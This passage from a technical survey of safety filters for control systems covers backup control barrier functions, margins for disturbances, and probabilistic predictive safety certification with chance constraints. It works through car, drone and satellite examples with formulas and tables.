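Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, remove the difficulty by measuring every input against the backup input:

∇h(φ(τ, x)) Φ(τ, x) g(x) (u − k_b(x)) ≥ −α(h(φ(τ, x)))

If u equals k_b(x), the left-hand side is zero, and the right-hand side is never positive in C_I, so the backup input always satisfies the inequality there. The inequality omits the slope of h along the run. If the run comes closest to a limit at a point in the middle, that slope is zero at that point, so omitting it changes nothing there. In the car example, the inequality becomes a ≤ −3 + γ × (predicted distance)/τ. On the edge of C_I, it permits exactly the backup's braking.

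### What it costs to compute

The computer has to simulate the sensitivities along with the run. The sensitivity matrix Φ starts as the identity and follows dΦ/dτ = F(φ)Φ, where F is the matrix of derivatives of the backup dynamics with respect to the state. For the car, this adds 36 numbers to the six state variables.

The condition also has to hold at every instant of the run, which would mean infinitely many inequalities. In practice, the filter checks points that are Δ seconds apart and adds a margin for the gaps. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give this margin as at least

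ε = (Δ/2) × (greatest slope of h) × (greatest speed at which the state changes)

The margin includes a factor of one half because no instant is more than half a step from the nearest check. For a car travelling at up to 18 metres per second with checks every tenth of a second, the margin is about 0.9 metres. Checks every 0.02 seconds reduce it to 0.18 metres but increase the number of inequalities for a six-second run from about 60 to about 300. In the braking example, the whole margin is unnecessary because the distance falls until the car stops and is therefore smallest at the last check, but a general bound can't assume this.

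Rabiee and Hoagg replace all these inequalities with a single one. They combine the values of h along the run and the value of h_b at its end into a *soft minimum*:

softmin(z_1, …, z_M) = −(1/ρ) log(e^(−ρz_1) + … + e^(−ρz_M))

This is a smooth function that never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most log(M)/ρ. With 62 values, the shortfall is at most 0.41 for ρ = 10 and 0.04 for ρ = 100, but a larger ρ makes the function change more sharply. Their filter also solves a small linear program to measure how close the inequality is to having no solution, and blends smoothly into the backup law as it gets closer. They prove that the resulting input is continuous, stays within its limits, and keeps the state in a subset of the safe set.

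The 2026 papers on larger safe sets, discussed below, mostly assume that checks on a fine enough grid cover the whole run, including the gaps between checks. This may well be reasonable, but an engineer who wants the guarantee for a real machine still has to calculate the margin needed for those gaps.

### Fixed law or planned trajectory

With the same model, limits, horizon and terminal set, a planned filter certifies at least as many states as a fixed law, because the fixed law's run is one of the plans the search could find. This ignores the small difference between inputs that vary continuously and inputs that change in steps. The car 30 metres from the obstacle shows how large the gap between the two methods can be. A fixed law can brake harder in an emergency or steer around the obstacle only if an engineer has built that in.

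The fixed law usually needs less computing time. A planned filter with 30 steps and two inputs must search over 60 numbers, while the fixed-law filter runs one simulation and then solves for two. In Uzun and Daş's simulation of a drone with six state variables, computing a five-second backup run takes a median of 1.2 milliseconds. A fixed number of simulation steps also takes about the same time whatever the state, which helps when a computer has to meet a deadline. But a gentle backup needs a longer horizon, which reduces the saving.

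Proofs about the safe set are also easier with a fixed backup controller, because a simulation either passes the test or doesn't, and there is no solver that could fail to find an existing backup. The proof for the complete filter is more complicated, because barrier conditions are stated in continuous time, while a real computer holds each input constant until the next update and the state can drift towards a limit in between. The planned filter's proof uses discrete time from the start.

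Both approaches need a terminal invariant set. Engineers usually linearise the dynamics around an equilibrium, such as hover for a drone, and prove that a simple feedback law keeps the system in a small ellipsoid around it. Input limits shrink the ellipsoid further. Most recent work tries to construct a large safe set from this small one.

### Getting a larger safe set

The law that keeps the system in the backup set does not have to be the one that brings it there. van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, simulate a combination of two laws:

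k_s(x) = (1 − η(x))·k_e(x) + η(x)·k_b(x)

The weight η changes smoothly and equals 1 in C_B. The *expanding controller* k_e therefore acts only outside C_B, and it needs no proof that it can hold the system in any set. In the car example, k_e could brake fully while k_b only keeps a parked car parked, which would recover the 18.75-metre stopping distance. The proof of invariance is unchanged because the combined law is itself a valid backup law. In a simulation of a mass that had to stay between two position limits, multiplying the feedback gains of the expanding controller by 30 produced a much larger safe set. A badly chosen k_e can fail to enlarge the safe set beyond C_B, but it cannot make the set smaller than C_B.

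They also adjust k_e during operation to move the end of the simulated run deeper into C_B. They tested this on a simulated drone that had to land in a narrow space. The standard filter stopped the drone well short of the goal, a fixed expanding controller got it much closer, and only the adaptive version reached it. The ideal expanding controller would solve an optimal control problem from every state, but the fixed law was supposed to avoid that search.

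Another option is to use several backups. If each state in a collection of sets has a backup that works from there, the union of the sets is also safe. The hard part is writing one filter for the whole union that doesn't jump between laws. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) adds a variable to the quadratic program that relaxes the inequalities of any set the system is not currently in. In its example, a satellite with weak thrusters has to keep its heat shield within a certain angle of a fixed direction. The satellite could not reach the border of the permitted region with a single backup, but five backup laws, each aiming for a different orientation, let it follow a path around that border.

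The proof requires the backups to be compatible, meaning that where their sets overlap, a single input must satisfy the conditions of all the sets involved. This can fail for a car heading straight at an obstacle. At the last moment when the car can still pass on either side, steering to one side is safe but gives up the escape on the other, and no single input preserves both.

Uzun and Daş enlarge the terminal set with earlier backup runs, much as Wabersich and Zeilinger do with earlier plans. Their filter places a chain of overlapping balls along a run. It sizes the balls so that the backup law carries every state in one ball into the next, and the last ball lies in the backup set or in an older ball. A new simulated run may end in any stored ball, since the rest of the way to the backup set is already certified. The method works for nonlinear dynamics because it never averages two trajectories,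 such as one that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right.

They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to descend through a slot one metre wide to a goal at height zero. The backup law returned the drone to a hover at 12 metres. With a five-second horizon, the standard filter stopped the drone at 8.64 metres, because the backup law could not return it to the hover in time from any lower. A 7.5-second horizon let the drone descend to 5.04 metres, and it needed a ten-second horizon to reach the goal. With the filter that used stored balls, the drone reached the goal with a five-second horizon.

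| | Five-second horizon with stored balls | Ten-second horizon, standard filter |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest point reached | the goal | the goal |
| Median time to compute the backup run | 1.2 ms | 2.5 ms |

The time for the other computations in each step rose from 0.6 to at most 1.1 milliseconds as the store grew to 6,229 balls, so the net saving was modest. The search for new chains takes further computing time between updates, and Uzun and Daş have not yet found a way to limit the number of balls. In a longer mission, the store could require more computing time than the longer horizon it replaces.

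The remaining approach enlarges a small backup set at the design stage. In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) compute the larger set together with a control law for it. The new set must lie within the limits, the law must use permitted inputs, and every trajectory that starts in the new set must reach the old one within a fixed time without leaving the new one. The old backup law takes over when the trajectory reaches the old set, so the new set is invariant under the two laws together. Chun and colleagues express each requirement as a polynomial that must be a sum of squares, because such a polynomial is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 equals (x − 1)² + 1, so it is positive for every x. A computer can search for such decompositions efficiently.

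In simulations by Chun and colleagues of a sliding mass and a drone's horizontal motion, the new sets noticeably enlarged the certified regions. The practical gain for the drone was small, since its original controller remained active only slightly longer. The method needs polynomial dynamics, so for the drone they replaced the sine of the roll angle with a cubic. The certificate therefore applies to the approximate model, and an engineer has to account for the difference separately. The search alternates between two groups of unknowns and may not find the largest possible set. It also becomes computationally demanding as the number of state variables grows, a problem they leave to future work.

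### Disturbances and unknown parameters

All these simulations assume that the model is right. The 2024 method of van Wijk and colleagues allows for an unknown disturbance whose size never exceeds a known limit ξ. They simulate the backup law without the disturbance and surround the run with a tube that widens over time. After τ seconds, the real system can be at most

δ(τ) = (ξ/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

away from the simulated one, where L bounds how quickly neighbouring states can move apart under the backup law. The run must stay far enough from the limits to leave room for the tube, and the backup law must keep the system in C_B under every permitted disturbance.

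The exponential makes this bound very conservative over long horizons. For the gently braking car, L is 1. If ξ is 0.1, the tube is 17 centimetres wide on each side after one second and 14.7 metres after five. By direct calculation, the disturbance can shift the car's position by only about 1.4 metres in five seconds. Van Wijk and colleagues recommend bounds tailored to the system where possible. If the backup law pulls neighbouring trajectories together, as many laws that steer towards a resting point do, the tube's width levels off instead of growing exponentially.

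The filter can also estimate the disturbance while the system runs. In van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, an observer compares the measured motion with the motion the model predicts, and the filter includes the estimated disturbance in its simulation. The margin then only has to cover the error of the estimate, which is at most

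e^(−λt)·δ_d + (δ_v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

Here δ_d limits the size of the disturbance, δ_v limits how fast it changes, and λ is the gain of the observer. With δ_d = 1, δ_v = 0.1 and λ = 2, the bound falls from 1 to 0.18 after one second and approaches 0.05. The filter therefore needs a much smaller margin for a steady crosswind after the first few moments. Raising the gain tightens the bound, but the formula assumes perfect measurements, and with real sensors a high gain amplifies noise. The simulation also has to hold the current estimate constant over the whole horizon, so the margin must allow for later changes in the wind.

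Daş and colleagues apply the same idea to uncertain constants, such as a drone's mass or the strength of a car's brakes. An estimator narrows the range of each constant as data come in, and the filter reduces its margins accordingly. The range shrinks only if the data are informative, so the estimate of brake strength can't improve if the car never brakes. Uncertain brake strength poses an extra problem because it multiplies the input that the filter chooses. Daş and colleagues rewrite the worst case over all remaining values so that the filter still only has to solve a quadratic program.

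These guarantees are absolute if the assumed ranges are correct. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest calculating the disturbance limits from simulations or test data. A finite set of tests can miss the strongest gust, and a filter built on the results would then offer no guarantee against it.

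## Proofs when the model is uncertain: constraints that hold with a stated probability

The filters in the last two sections need a bound on the disturbance. The most common model of noise, the Gaussian distribution or bell curve, has no such bound, because large disturbances are rare but never impossible. Wabersich and colleagues therefore developed *probabilistic model predictive safety certification*, a version of the predictive filter that guarantees the constraints hold with a stated probability. It also allows for errors in a model learned from data.

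### Why there is no worst case

Suppose gusts push a car sideways by a Gaussian-distributed distance with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre per time step, and an engineer designs the tube for pushes of up to 5 centimetres. A gust exceeds this limit about once in 1.7 million steps, or once in every 48 hours of driving at ten steps a second. A higher limit makes such gusts rarer but doesn't rule them out, because a Gaussian disturbance can be arbitrarily large. A tube that allowed for every possible gust would be infinitely wide.

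*Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) illustrates this with a system whose next state is its current state plus Gaussian noise. After one step, the system could be anywhere, so listing the states it could reach gives no information.

No real gust can push a car a kilometre sideways in a tenth of a second, so an engineer could cut off the distribution and use the worst-case method. But the cut-off would be a guess, and a tube wide enough for the largest conceivable gust could fill the lane. The Gaussian model also makes learning much easier, because the calculations that update a model from data then have simple exact solutions.

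### Chance constraints

A *chance constraint* requires a limit to hold with at least a stated probability. The filter has one for the state and one for the input:

Pr(x(k) ∈ X) ≥ p_x and Pr(u(k) ∈ U) ≥ p_u, for every step k ≥ 0

In the simulated car example, both levels are 98%. At any given step, the car must therefore be within its limits with a probability of at least 98%, which is a weaker requirement than a 98% chance of staying within them for the whole drive.

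The probability covers both the noise and the unknown constants of the car's dynamics. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) state explicitly in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* that the probability is calculated from what is known at the start of the drive. If a gust has just pushed the car to within a centimetre of the lane limit, the chance of crossing it at the next step may be far above 2%. This is consistent with the constraint, because such a gust was unlikely when the drive began.

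The limit on the input also holds only with some probability, because the filter corrects deviations with feedback, and a large enough deviation calls for more steering than the wheels can provide. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, note that input limits can stay absolute if the disturbances are bounded, or if the system is stable without feedback, so that K can be zero. A car's position in its lane is not stable without feedback, because a car that points slightly to one side keeps drifting that way until someone steers.

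### The plan and the deviation from it

The filter uses a linear model with two kinds of error:

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) + w_θ(x(k), u(k)) + w_s(k)

The matrices A and B come from data. The noise w_s takes a new random value at every step. The model error w_θ is the difference between the true dynamics and the linear prediction at the current state and input. Here θ stands for the unknown constants of the true dynamics, such as brake strength.

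As in the robust version of the filter, the computer plans for an undisturbed copy of the car. The copy starts in the same state as the real car, and its *nominal* state z and input v follow z(k+1) = Az(k) + Bv(k). The feedback u = v + K(x − z) pulls the real car towards the copy.

Write e = x − z for the error, the deviation of the real car from the plan. Subtracting the nominal dynamics from the real ones gives

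e(k+1) = Ax + B(v + Ke) + w_θ + w_s − Az − Bv = (A + BK)e(k) + w_θ(k) + w_s(k)

The planned input v cancels out, so the noise builds up in the error in the same way whatever the learned controller proposes or the filter plans. An engineer can therefore calculate the tube before the car drives. The proposals affect the error only through w_θ, which depends on the state and the input.

### Probabilistic reachable sets

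A *probabilistic reachable set* replaces the robust tube. It is a set R that contains the error with at least a stated probability p at every step, if the error starts at zero:

e(0) = 0 implies Pr(e(k) ∈ R) ≥ p, for every k ≥ 0

Take a car whose feedback halves its sideways deviation at every step, with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The variance of the deviation, in square centimetres, follows

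s²(k+1) = s²(k)/4 + 25

The standard deviation is 5 centimetres after one step and 5.6 after two, and it levels off at about 5.8. A Gaussian variable lies within 2.33 standard deviations of its mean with 98% probability, so the interval of ±13.4 centimetres is a probabilistic reachable set at that level. This interval is slightly wider than necessary in the first few steps.

Unlike with the robust set Ω, the deviation can leave this interval, but the feedback keeps pulling it back. In the long run, the deviation is outside the interval in about 2% of steps.

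### Separating the model error from the noise

Model error needs different treatment from noise. If a car's steering pulls slightly to the left, it does so at every step, and the deviations add up where random ones would partly cancel. The size of the model error also depends on where the learned controller takes the car, so nobody can assign it a distribution in advance. Moussa, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise*, calculate the combined effect of model error and noise, but they assume that the uncertain parameters are redrawn at random at every step, which suits a fluctuating quantity better than an unknown constant.

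Because the error equation is linear, the error splits into a model part e_m and a noise part e_s that add up to e:

- e_m(k+1) = (A + BK)e_m(k) + w_θ(k)
- e_s(k+1) = (A + BK)e_s(k) + w_s(k)

The model part of the error, e_m, is bounded for the worst case. Suppose the data show that, with probability p_θ, the true constants lie in a region where the model error stays in a bounded set W_θ. The robust method then gives an invariant set E that contains e_m for all time. The noise part, e_s, lies in a probabilistic reachable set R_s with probability p_s at each step.

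The complete tube R, written E ⊕ R_s, consists of every sum of a point in E and a point in R_s, so e is in R whenever e_m is in E and e_s is in R_s. Wabersich and colleagues prove that R is a probabilistic reachable set at level p_θ·p_s. If p_θ and p_s are both 99%, the level is 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01%.

Multiplying the two probabilities is valid because it only requires the unknown constants to be independent of the future noise. Whether the constants lie in the region depends on the car and the recorded data, while whether e_s is in R_s depends only on noise that has yet to occur. The errors e_m and e_s are not themselves independent, because the model error e_m depends on the car's state, which past noise has affected, but the product does not require them to be. Independence also makes little difference to the result, since without it the two 1% risks could add up to at most 2%, which still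 leaves 98%.

In the car example, suppose the model error shifts the car by at most 2 centimetres per step. The deviation it causes never exceeds 4 centimetres, because each step halves the existing deviation and adds at most 2 centimetres. The deviation caused by noise stays within 14.9 centimetres with 99% probability. Together, these bounds give a tube that extends 18.9 centimetres to each side, so a lane limit of 1 metre leaves the planner about 81 centimetres.

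### The filter and its main theorem

At every step, the computer looks for nominal inputs v_0, …, v_{N−1} that minimise

‖u_L(k) − v_0 − K(x(k) − z_0)‖

subject to

- z_0 = z(k), where z(k) is the state that the previous plan predicted for this step;
- z_{i+1} = Az_i + Bv_i;
- z_i lies in X ⊖ R_x and v_i lies in U ⊖ KR_u;
- z_N lies in the terminal set Z_f.

The symbol ⊖ stands for *constraint tightening*. A nominal state lies in X ⊖ R_x if adding any error in R_x keeps it within the limits X. The input limits are tightened by R_u in the same way, to leave room for the feedback. R_x and R_u are tubes at the levels p_x and p_u. The terminal set must lie within the tightened state limits, and the terminal controller must keep the nominal state in that set using inputs within the tightened input limits.

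The filter applies v_0 + K(x(k) − z_0), which equals the learned controller's proposal whenever a plan allows it.

The main theorem is that if the problem has a solution at the start, with z(0) = x(0), then both chance constraints hold at every later step, whatever the learned controller proposes. The proof combines three facts:

- The error follows its linear equation from e(0) = 0 throughout the drive, because replanning changes only v, which has cancelled out. By the definition of the tubes, e(k) lies in R_x with probability at least p_x at every step, and in R_u with probability at least p_u.
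- The planning problem always has a solution. The nominal car has no disturbances, so the shifted-plan argument for an exact model applies to it.
- The nominal state z(k) therefore always lies in X ⊖ R_x. Whenever e(k) lies in R_x, the real state z(k) + e(k) lies in X, so it does so with probability at least p_x. The same reasoning applies to the input.

The second fact holds with certainty. The computer can always find a plan, even after a gust has pushed the real car out of its lane.

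### Why the plan never restarts from the measurement

The plan starts from a predicted state, even though the computer has just measured the real one. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's robust filter, the computer can start the plan from any point within Ω of the real state, and a suitable one always exists because the disturbance is bounded.

With Gaussian noise, this can fail. Suppose the tightened lane limit is 87 centimetres, the nominal car is 60 centimetres from the centre line, and a gust pushes the real car to 90. The real car is still in its lane, but a plan that started from its position would break the tightened limit immediately, so the problem would have no solution and the filter would have no input to apply. A plan that continues from 60 centimetres is unaffected, and the feedback brings the real car back towards it.

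Restarting also undermines the proof. The calculation of the probabilistic reachable set assumes an error that starts at zero once and then evolves linearly. If the computer resets the error whenever a measurement allows it, the timing of the resets depends on the noise, so the calculation no longer applies.

An earlier compromise, in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets* (Hewing and Zeilinger, 2018), restarts the plan from the measurement whenever that is feasible and otherwise continues from the prediction. Its guarantee requires a symmetric tube and noise with a single central peak. With skewed noise, a deviation to one side can leave room for a rare large push to the other side, so removing that deviation can increase the risk.

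In the method of Hewing and colleagues, which the filter shares, the measurement acts on the plan only through the objective. This removes the conditions on the noise, but it has a drawback when the model is badly wrong. They simulated a moving mass whose velocity had to stay below 3 in either direction with a probability of at least 80% at each step. The tube took up 1.53 of this, leaving 1.47 for the plan. They ran each controller 1,000 times, and recorded the share of runs that broke the limit at the worst step:

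| | Correct model | Actuator at one fifth of its modelled strength |
|---|---|---|
| Plan continues from the prediction | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Plan restarts from the measurement when feasible | 6.9% | 11.0% |

With the weak actuator, the violation rate of the plan that never restarted was barely below the permitted 20%. The nominal mass responded to the planned inputs as the model predicted, while the real one fell further and further behind. Hewing and colleagues found that penalizing predicted violations reduced the rate to 11.3%. The penalty raised the running cost by 28%, but the cost was still lower than with restarting.

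Köhler and Zeilinger let the computer choose any starting point on the line between the prediction and the measurement:

z_0 = (1 − λ)·(prediction) + λ·(measurement), with λ between 0 and 1

A solution always exists because λ = 0 is always allowed. Moving towards the measurement multiplies the present error by 1 − λ. If the noise is symmetric with a central peak and the tube is symmetric and convex, this cannot reduce the probability that later errors stay in the tube. So it isn't necessary to ignore the measurement when choosing the starting point. However, the proof assumes a known linear model with random noise, and it would have to be extended to cover the safety filter's model error.

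### From data to a bound on the model error

Wabersich and colleagues set out six steps for designing a filter from recorded data. Steps 1 and 2 produce the model and a bound on its error.

In step 1, engineers fit A and B by *Bayesian linear regression*, which gives a probability distribution for each coefficient as well as a best estimate. The starting point is a prior distribution that represents what is known before any data come in. For the simulated car, this is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 10 for every coefficient, which is very vague. Let the columns of a matrix D hold the recorded states and inputs, let y_i hold the measured next values of state variable i, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The coefficients for that variable then have a Gaussian distribution with

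- inverse covariance C_i = DDᵀ/σ² + (prior covariance)⁻¹
- mean C_i⁻¹Dy_i/σ²

The means form the matrices A and B. Each C_i grows as data accumulate, so the uncertainty shrinks, but only if the data are informative. The car's data are 300 transitions from a 30-second drive, recorded at ten per second, with σ = 0.01. For a coefficient that multiplies an input with a typical size of 0.1, the inverse variance is about 300 × 0.1²/0.01² = 30,000, so the standard deviation is about 0.006. If the input had stayed at zero throughout the drive, the standard deviation would still be the prior's 3.2.

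In step 2, the engineers find a region that contains all the true coefficients with probability p_θ. The car has six state variables and two inputs, so the model has 6 × 8 = 48 coefficients. The region is the ellipsoid

(θ − θ̄)ᵀC(θ − θ̄) ≤ χ²₄₈(p_θ)

where θ̄ is the vector of means, C is built from the six matrices C_i, and χ²₄₈ is the quantile of the chi-squared distribution with 48 degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of 48 squared standard Gaussian variables). At 99% the quantile is about 73.7, so the ellipsoid extends 8.6 standard deviations in each direction. A single coefficient would need only 2.6, but the region has to cover all 48 at once.

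The computer then encloses the ellipsoid in a shape with flat faces and checks only its corners. A simple choice is a shape with 96 corners, one beyond each end of the ellipsoid's 48 axes, and each √48 ≈ 6.9 times as far from the center as the end of the axis. For each corner, the computer finds the largest difference between the prediction of the model at that corner and that of the mean model over all relevant states and inputs. The largest of these differences is w_max, and the set W_θ is a ball with this radius.

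This takes little computation but is cautious. The corners represent much more extreme models than the data support, and a single radius must cover errors in metres, radians and metres per second. The difference between two linear models also grows without limit as the state grows. Wabersich and colleagues therefore search a region somewhat larger than the permitted one and assume that the error grows no further outside it. They need this assumption because Gaussian noise can push the car out of any region.

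### How wide the noise tube is

Step 3 is to calculate the tube for the noise. The covariance of the noise part of the error settles at a matrix Σ that satisfies

Σ = (A + BK)Σ(A + BK)ᵀ + Σ_w

where Σ_w is the covariance of the noise at a single step. This is the matrix version of the recursion for s² in the lane example. The tube is the ellipsoid

R_s = { e : eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≤ p̃ }

and p̃ is its squared radius, measured in standard deviations. (Wabersich and colleagues print the ellipsoid without the inverse, which appears to be a slip, since the tube would then shrink as the noise grew. Hewing and Zeilinger give the form used here.)

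The size of p̃ depends on what the engineer knows about the noise. The Chebyshev bound holds for any distribution with the given covariance. For n state variables, it gives p̃ = n/(1 − p), so the car's six variables at 98% give p̃ = 6/0.02 = 300. If the noise is Gaussian, p̃ is the 98% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom, about 15.0. The Chebyshev tube is therefore √(300/15.0) ≈ 4.5 times wider in every direction.

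Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, derived a bound that lies between these two. It applies to *sub-Gaussian* noise, whose extreme values are no more likely than those of some Gaussian distribution. All bounded noise belongs to this class. The half-widths of the three tubes in six dimensions, in standard deviations, are:

| What the engineer knows | 98% | 99% | 99.99% |
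|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance only (Chebyshev) | 17.3 | 24.5 | 245 |
| Sub-Gaussian noise (Ao and colleagues) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 3.9 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

At 99.99%, the Chebyshev tube is too wide to be useful for almost any real machine, while the other two are only about a third wider than at 98%. The sub-Gaussian row uses the standard deviation of the comparison Gaussian, which can be larger than that of the noise.

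The Gaussian row is valid only if the noise is Gaussian. Ao and colleagues used simulated noise from several other distributions to test tubes meant to contain the error 95% of the time. At the worst step, the Gaussian tube contained the error in 89.4% of runs for a mass on a spring, but in only 63.6% for a landing rocket, where the noise was seven times stronger near the ground. Their own tube contained the error in at least 98.6% of runs in both cases, and the Chebyshev tube did so in more than 99.99%.

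The formula for Σ also assumes that the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the next, but a crosswind can last for minutes. In the lane example, suppose the push has the same standard deviation of 5 centimetres but stays constant throughout the drive. The deviation then settles at twice the push, so its standard deviation is 10 centimetres instead of 5.8. The tube of ±13.4 centimetres would contain the car with a probability of about 82% instead of 98%. Hewing and colleagues show how to calculate the tube from the covariance of the whole noise sequence. The main theorem's argument still works because the error equation remains linear, but the engineer has to know how the noise is correlated over time.

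Another method narrows the tube without assuming more about the noise. The six-dimensional ellipsoid bounds all the variables at once, but a lane limit concerns only the sideways position. Hewing and Zeilinger recommend calculating the tube for a limit from the distribution in that direction alone. For Gaussian noise and a probability of 98%, this reduces the half-width from 3.9 standard deviations to 2.3. The 98% then applies only to that limit, and the chance that the car meets all its limits at once can be lower.

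### From the tubes to a working filter

Step 4 is to find the invariant set E for the model error. Engineers fix its shape in advance with a matrix P and look for the smallest α for which the ellipsoid eᵀPe ≤ α is invariant. A sufficient condition is that there are two non-negative numbers τ_0 and τ_1 with τ_0α + τ_1 ≤ α, such that for every e and w

((A + BK)e + w)ᵀP((A + BK)e + w) ≤ τ_0·eᵀPe + τ_1·wᵀw/w_max²

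If e is in the ellipsoid and w is no longer than w_max, the right-hand side is at most τ_0α + τ_1, so the next error is also in the ellipsoid. In the lane example, the feedback halves the deviation and w_max is 2 centimetres. With P = 1, the condition holds for τ_0 = 1/2, τ_1 = 8 and α = 16, which gives the bound of 4 centimetres found earlier. For larger systems, a standard solver does the search.

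In step 5, the engineers add the two tubes together and tighten the limits. For the simulated car, Wabersich and colleagues report these changes:

| | Original limit | Limit for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre line | 1 m | 0.87 m |
| Steering angle | 0.7 rad | 0.64 rad |
| Hardest braking | 6 m/s² | 4.97 m/s² |
| Strongest acceleration | 2 m/s² | 0.44 m/s² |

The lane loses only 13 centimetres on each side, but the plan can use less than a quarter of the car's forward acceleration. Planned braking is also reduced, so a planned stop from the top speed of 19.8 metres per second takes about 39 metres instead of 33. The real car can still brake at 6 metres per second squared.

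Wabersich and colleagues repeated the calculation with different amounts of data, and more data left the plan more room. The extra data shrinks only the part of the tube that comes from model uncertainty. It does not reduce the noise, so the limits can never recover completely.

Step 6 is to choose a terminal set. The simplest choice is a single equilibrium. For the car, this is driving along the centre line with the wheels straight and no acceleration, and the terminal controller does nothing. The car doesn't have to stop, because the simulated road is straight and empty. The set can then grow from earlier plans, as in the robust filter. The argument for this is simpler here because the nominal states it uses have no disturbances.

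While the car is driving, the computer solves one convex problem at each step, about as hard as the one in ordinary MPC with the same horizon. All the probability calculations take place beforehand.

### Training a controller behind the filter

During training, the learning algorithm interacts with the car and the filter as a single system. This can slow learning, because many algorithms improve a controller through small adjustments and rely on these having small effects. If the filter switched abruptly between the proposal and a backup, a small adjustment could have a large effect.

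Wabersich and colleagues point out that the filter's output changes continuously with both the measured state and the proposal because the planning problem is convex. The computer can also calculate how much the output changes per unit change in the proposal, and the learning algorithm can use this. They also suggest adding a penalty to the training objective for the difference between the proposed and applied inputs, so that proposals the filter corrects score worse. Some performance is still lost if the best unrestricted controller uses inputs that the filter does not allow.

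### Beyond linear predictions

In the error equation, v cancels only because the model is linear. The simulated car is nonlinear, so W_θ has to contain the linear model's errors. For a nonlinear system, finding W_θ generally means solving a nonconvex problem, which Wabersich and colleagues suggest approximating on a grid. A strongly nonlinear machine could need such a large W_θ that no plan satisfies the tightened limits.

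Later methods plan with the nonlinear model directly. Köhler and Zeilinger (2024), in *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems*, keep the nominal state and the tightened limits but calculate the tube from how quickly neighbouring trajectories converge and an assumed bound on the noise covariance. They prove recursive feasibility and that the chance constraints hold, even when the noise is unbounded. Liu, Ma and Chen (2025), in *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, also shrink the safe set and plan as if there were no noise, so their method works with any standard planner. Their tight bound on how far noise can push the system from its plan makes safety probabilities such as 99.99% practical.

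## What the stated probability covers and what it leaves out

The filter keeps the simulated car within its limits with a probability of at least 98% at each time step. This does not give the probability that the car stays within them for all 60 steps of a learning episode, which a passenger would want to know.

### One step or the whole drive

*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of chance constraint. An individual constraint caps the probability of breaking one limit at one step. A stage-wise constraint, which is the kind the filter guarantees, caps the probability of breaking any limit at one step. A mission-wide constraint caps the probability of breaking any limit at any step of the drive.

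The chance that the car leaves its tube at least once in 60 steps depends on how the excursions fall across different drives:

- If they all fall in the same drives, the chance is 2%. In 98 drives out of 100 the car never leaves the tube, and in the other two it is outside the whole time.
- If the steps are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70%.
- If the excursions are spread as widely as possible, every drive has at least one. Adding up the risks gives an upper bound of 60 × 2% = 120%, which rules nothing out.

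In the previous section's lane example, the feedback halves the deviation at every step, so most excursions end within a step or two. The chance of at least one excursion in 60 steps is about 65%. On a longer drive, a new excursion starts about every six seconds.

Unlike the risk from noise, the risk from model error does not grow with the length of the drive, because the car's unknown constants stay the same throughout. If there is a 1% chance that these constants lie outside the region the engineers allowed for, that chance is still 1% however long the drive lasts.

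Engineers can obtain a guarantee for the whole drive by dividing the permitted risk among its steps. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give the level s that each of N steps needs for a mission-wide level S:

s ≥ (N − 1)/N + S/N

For 60 steps and 98%, each step needs about 99.967%. The table shows what this does to the noise tube in six dimensions, with half-widths in standard deviations:

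| | 98% at each step | 98% over 60 steps | 98% over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level needed at each step | 98% | 99.967% | 99.99994% |
| Gaussian tube | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Chebyshev tube | 17.3 | 134 | 3,286 |

For 60 steps, the Gaussian tube becomes about 29% wider, while the Chebyshev tube becomes nearly eight times wider. Wang and Gros object that this approach ignores the correlation between violations at different steps and becomes very conservative on long missions. With Gaussian noise, the extra width is still moderate after an hour because the tails of the distribution fall off quickly. But this holds only if the real noise has such tails. The simulated car's model came from 300 recorded transitions, which are far too few to show whether an event expected once in 3,000 steps is really that rare.

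Wang and Gros also point out that, under a mission-wide guarantee, bad luck during a drive can bring the system into a state from which the probability of finishing safely is lower than the level promised at the start. Suppose 100 cars set out with a 98% chance each, and all are still within their limits halfway. Ninety-five of them could now have a 99.9% chance of finishing safely and the other five only 62%, which still averages about 98%.

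In 2022, *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* reported no known stochastic MPC scheme that rigorously guaranteed a mission-wide constraint. Later methods, including one by Liu and colleagues, do bound the risk over a whole run of limited length.

### Why the run has to be limited

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives a small example of a system whose chance of staying safe falls towards zero as the run gets longer. The system's next state is its input plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the state must stay between −1 and 1. The best input is always zero, but even then the state has about a 32% chance of leaving that range at each step. Its chance of staying within the range for ten steps is about 2%.

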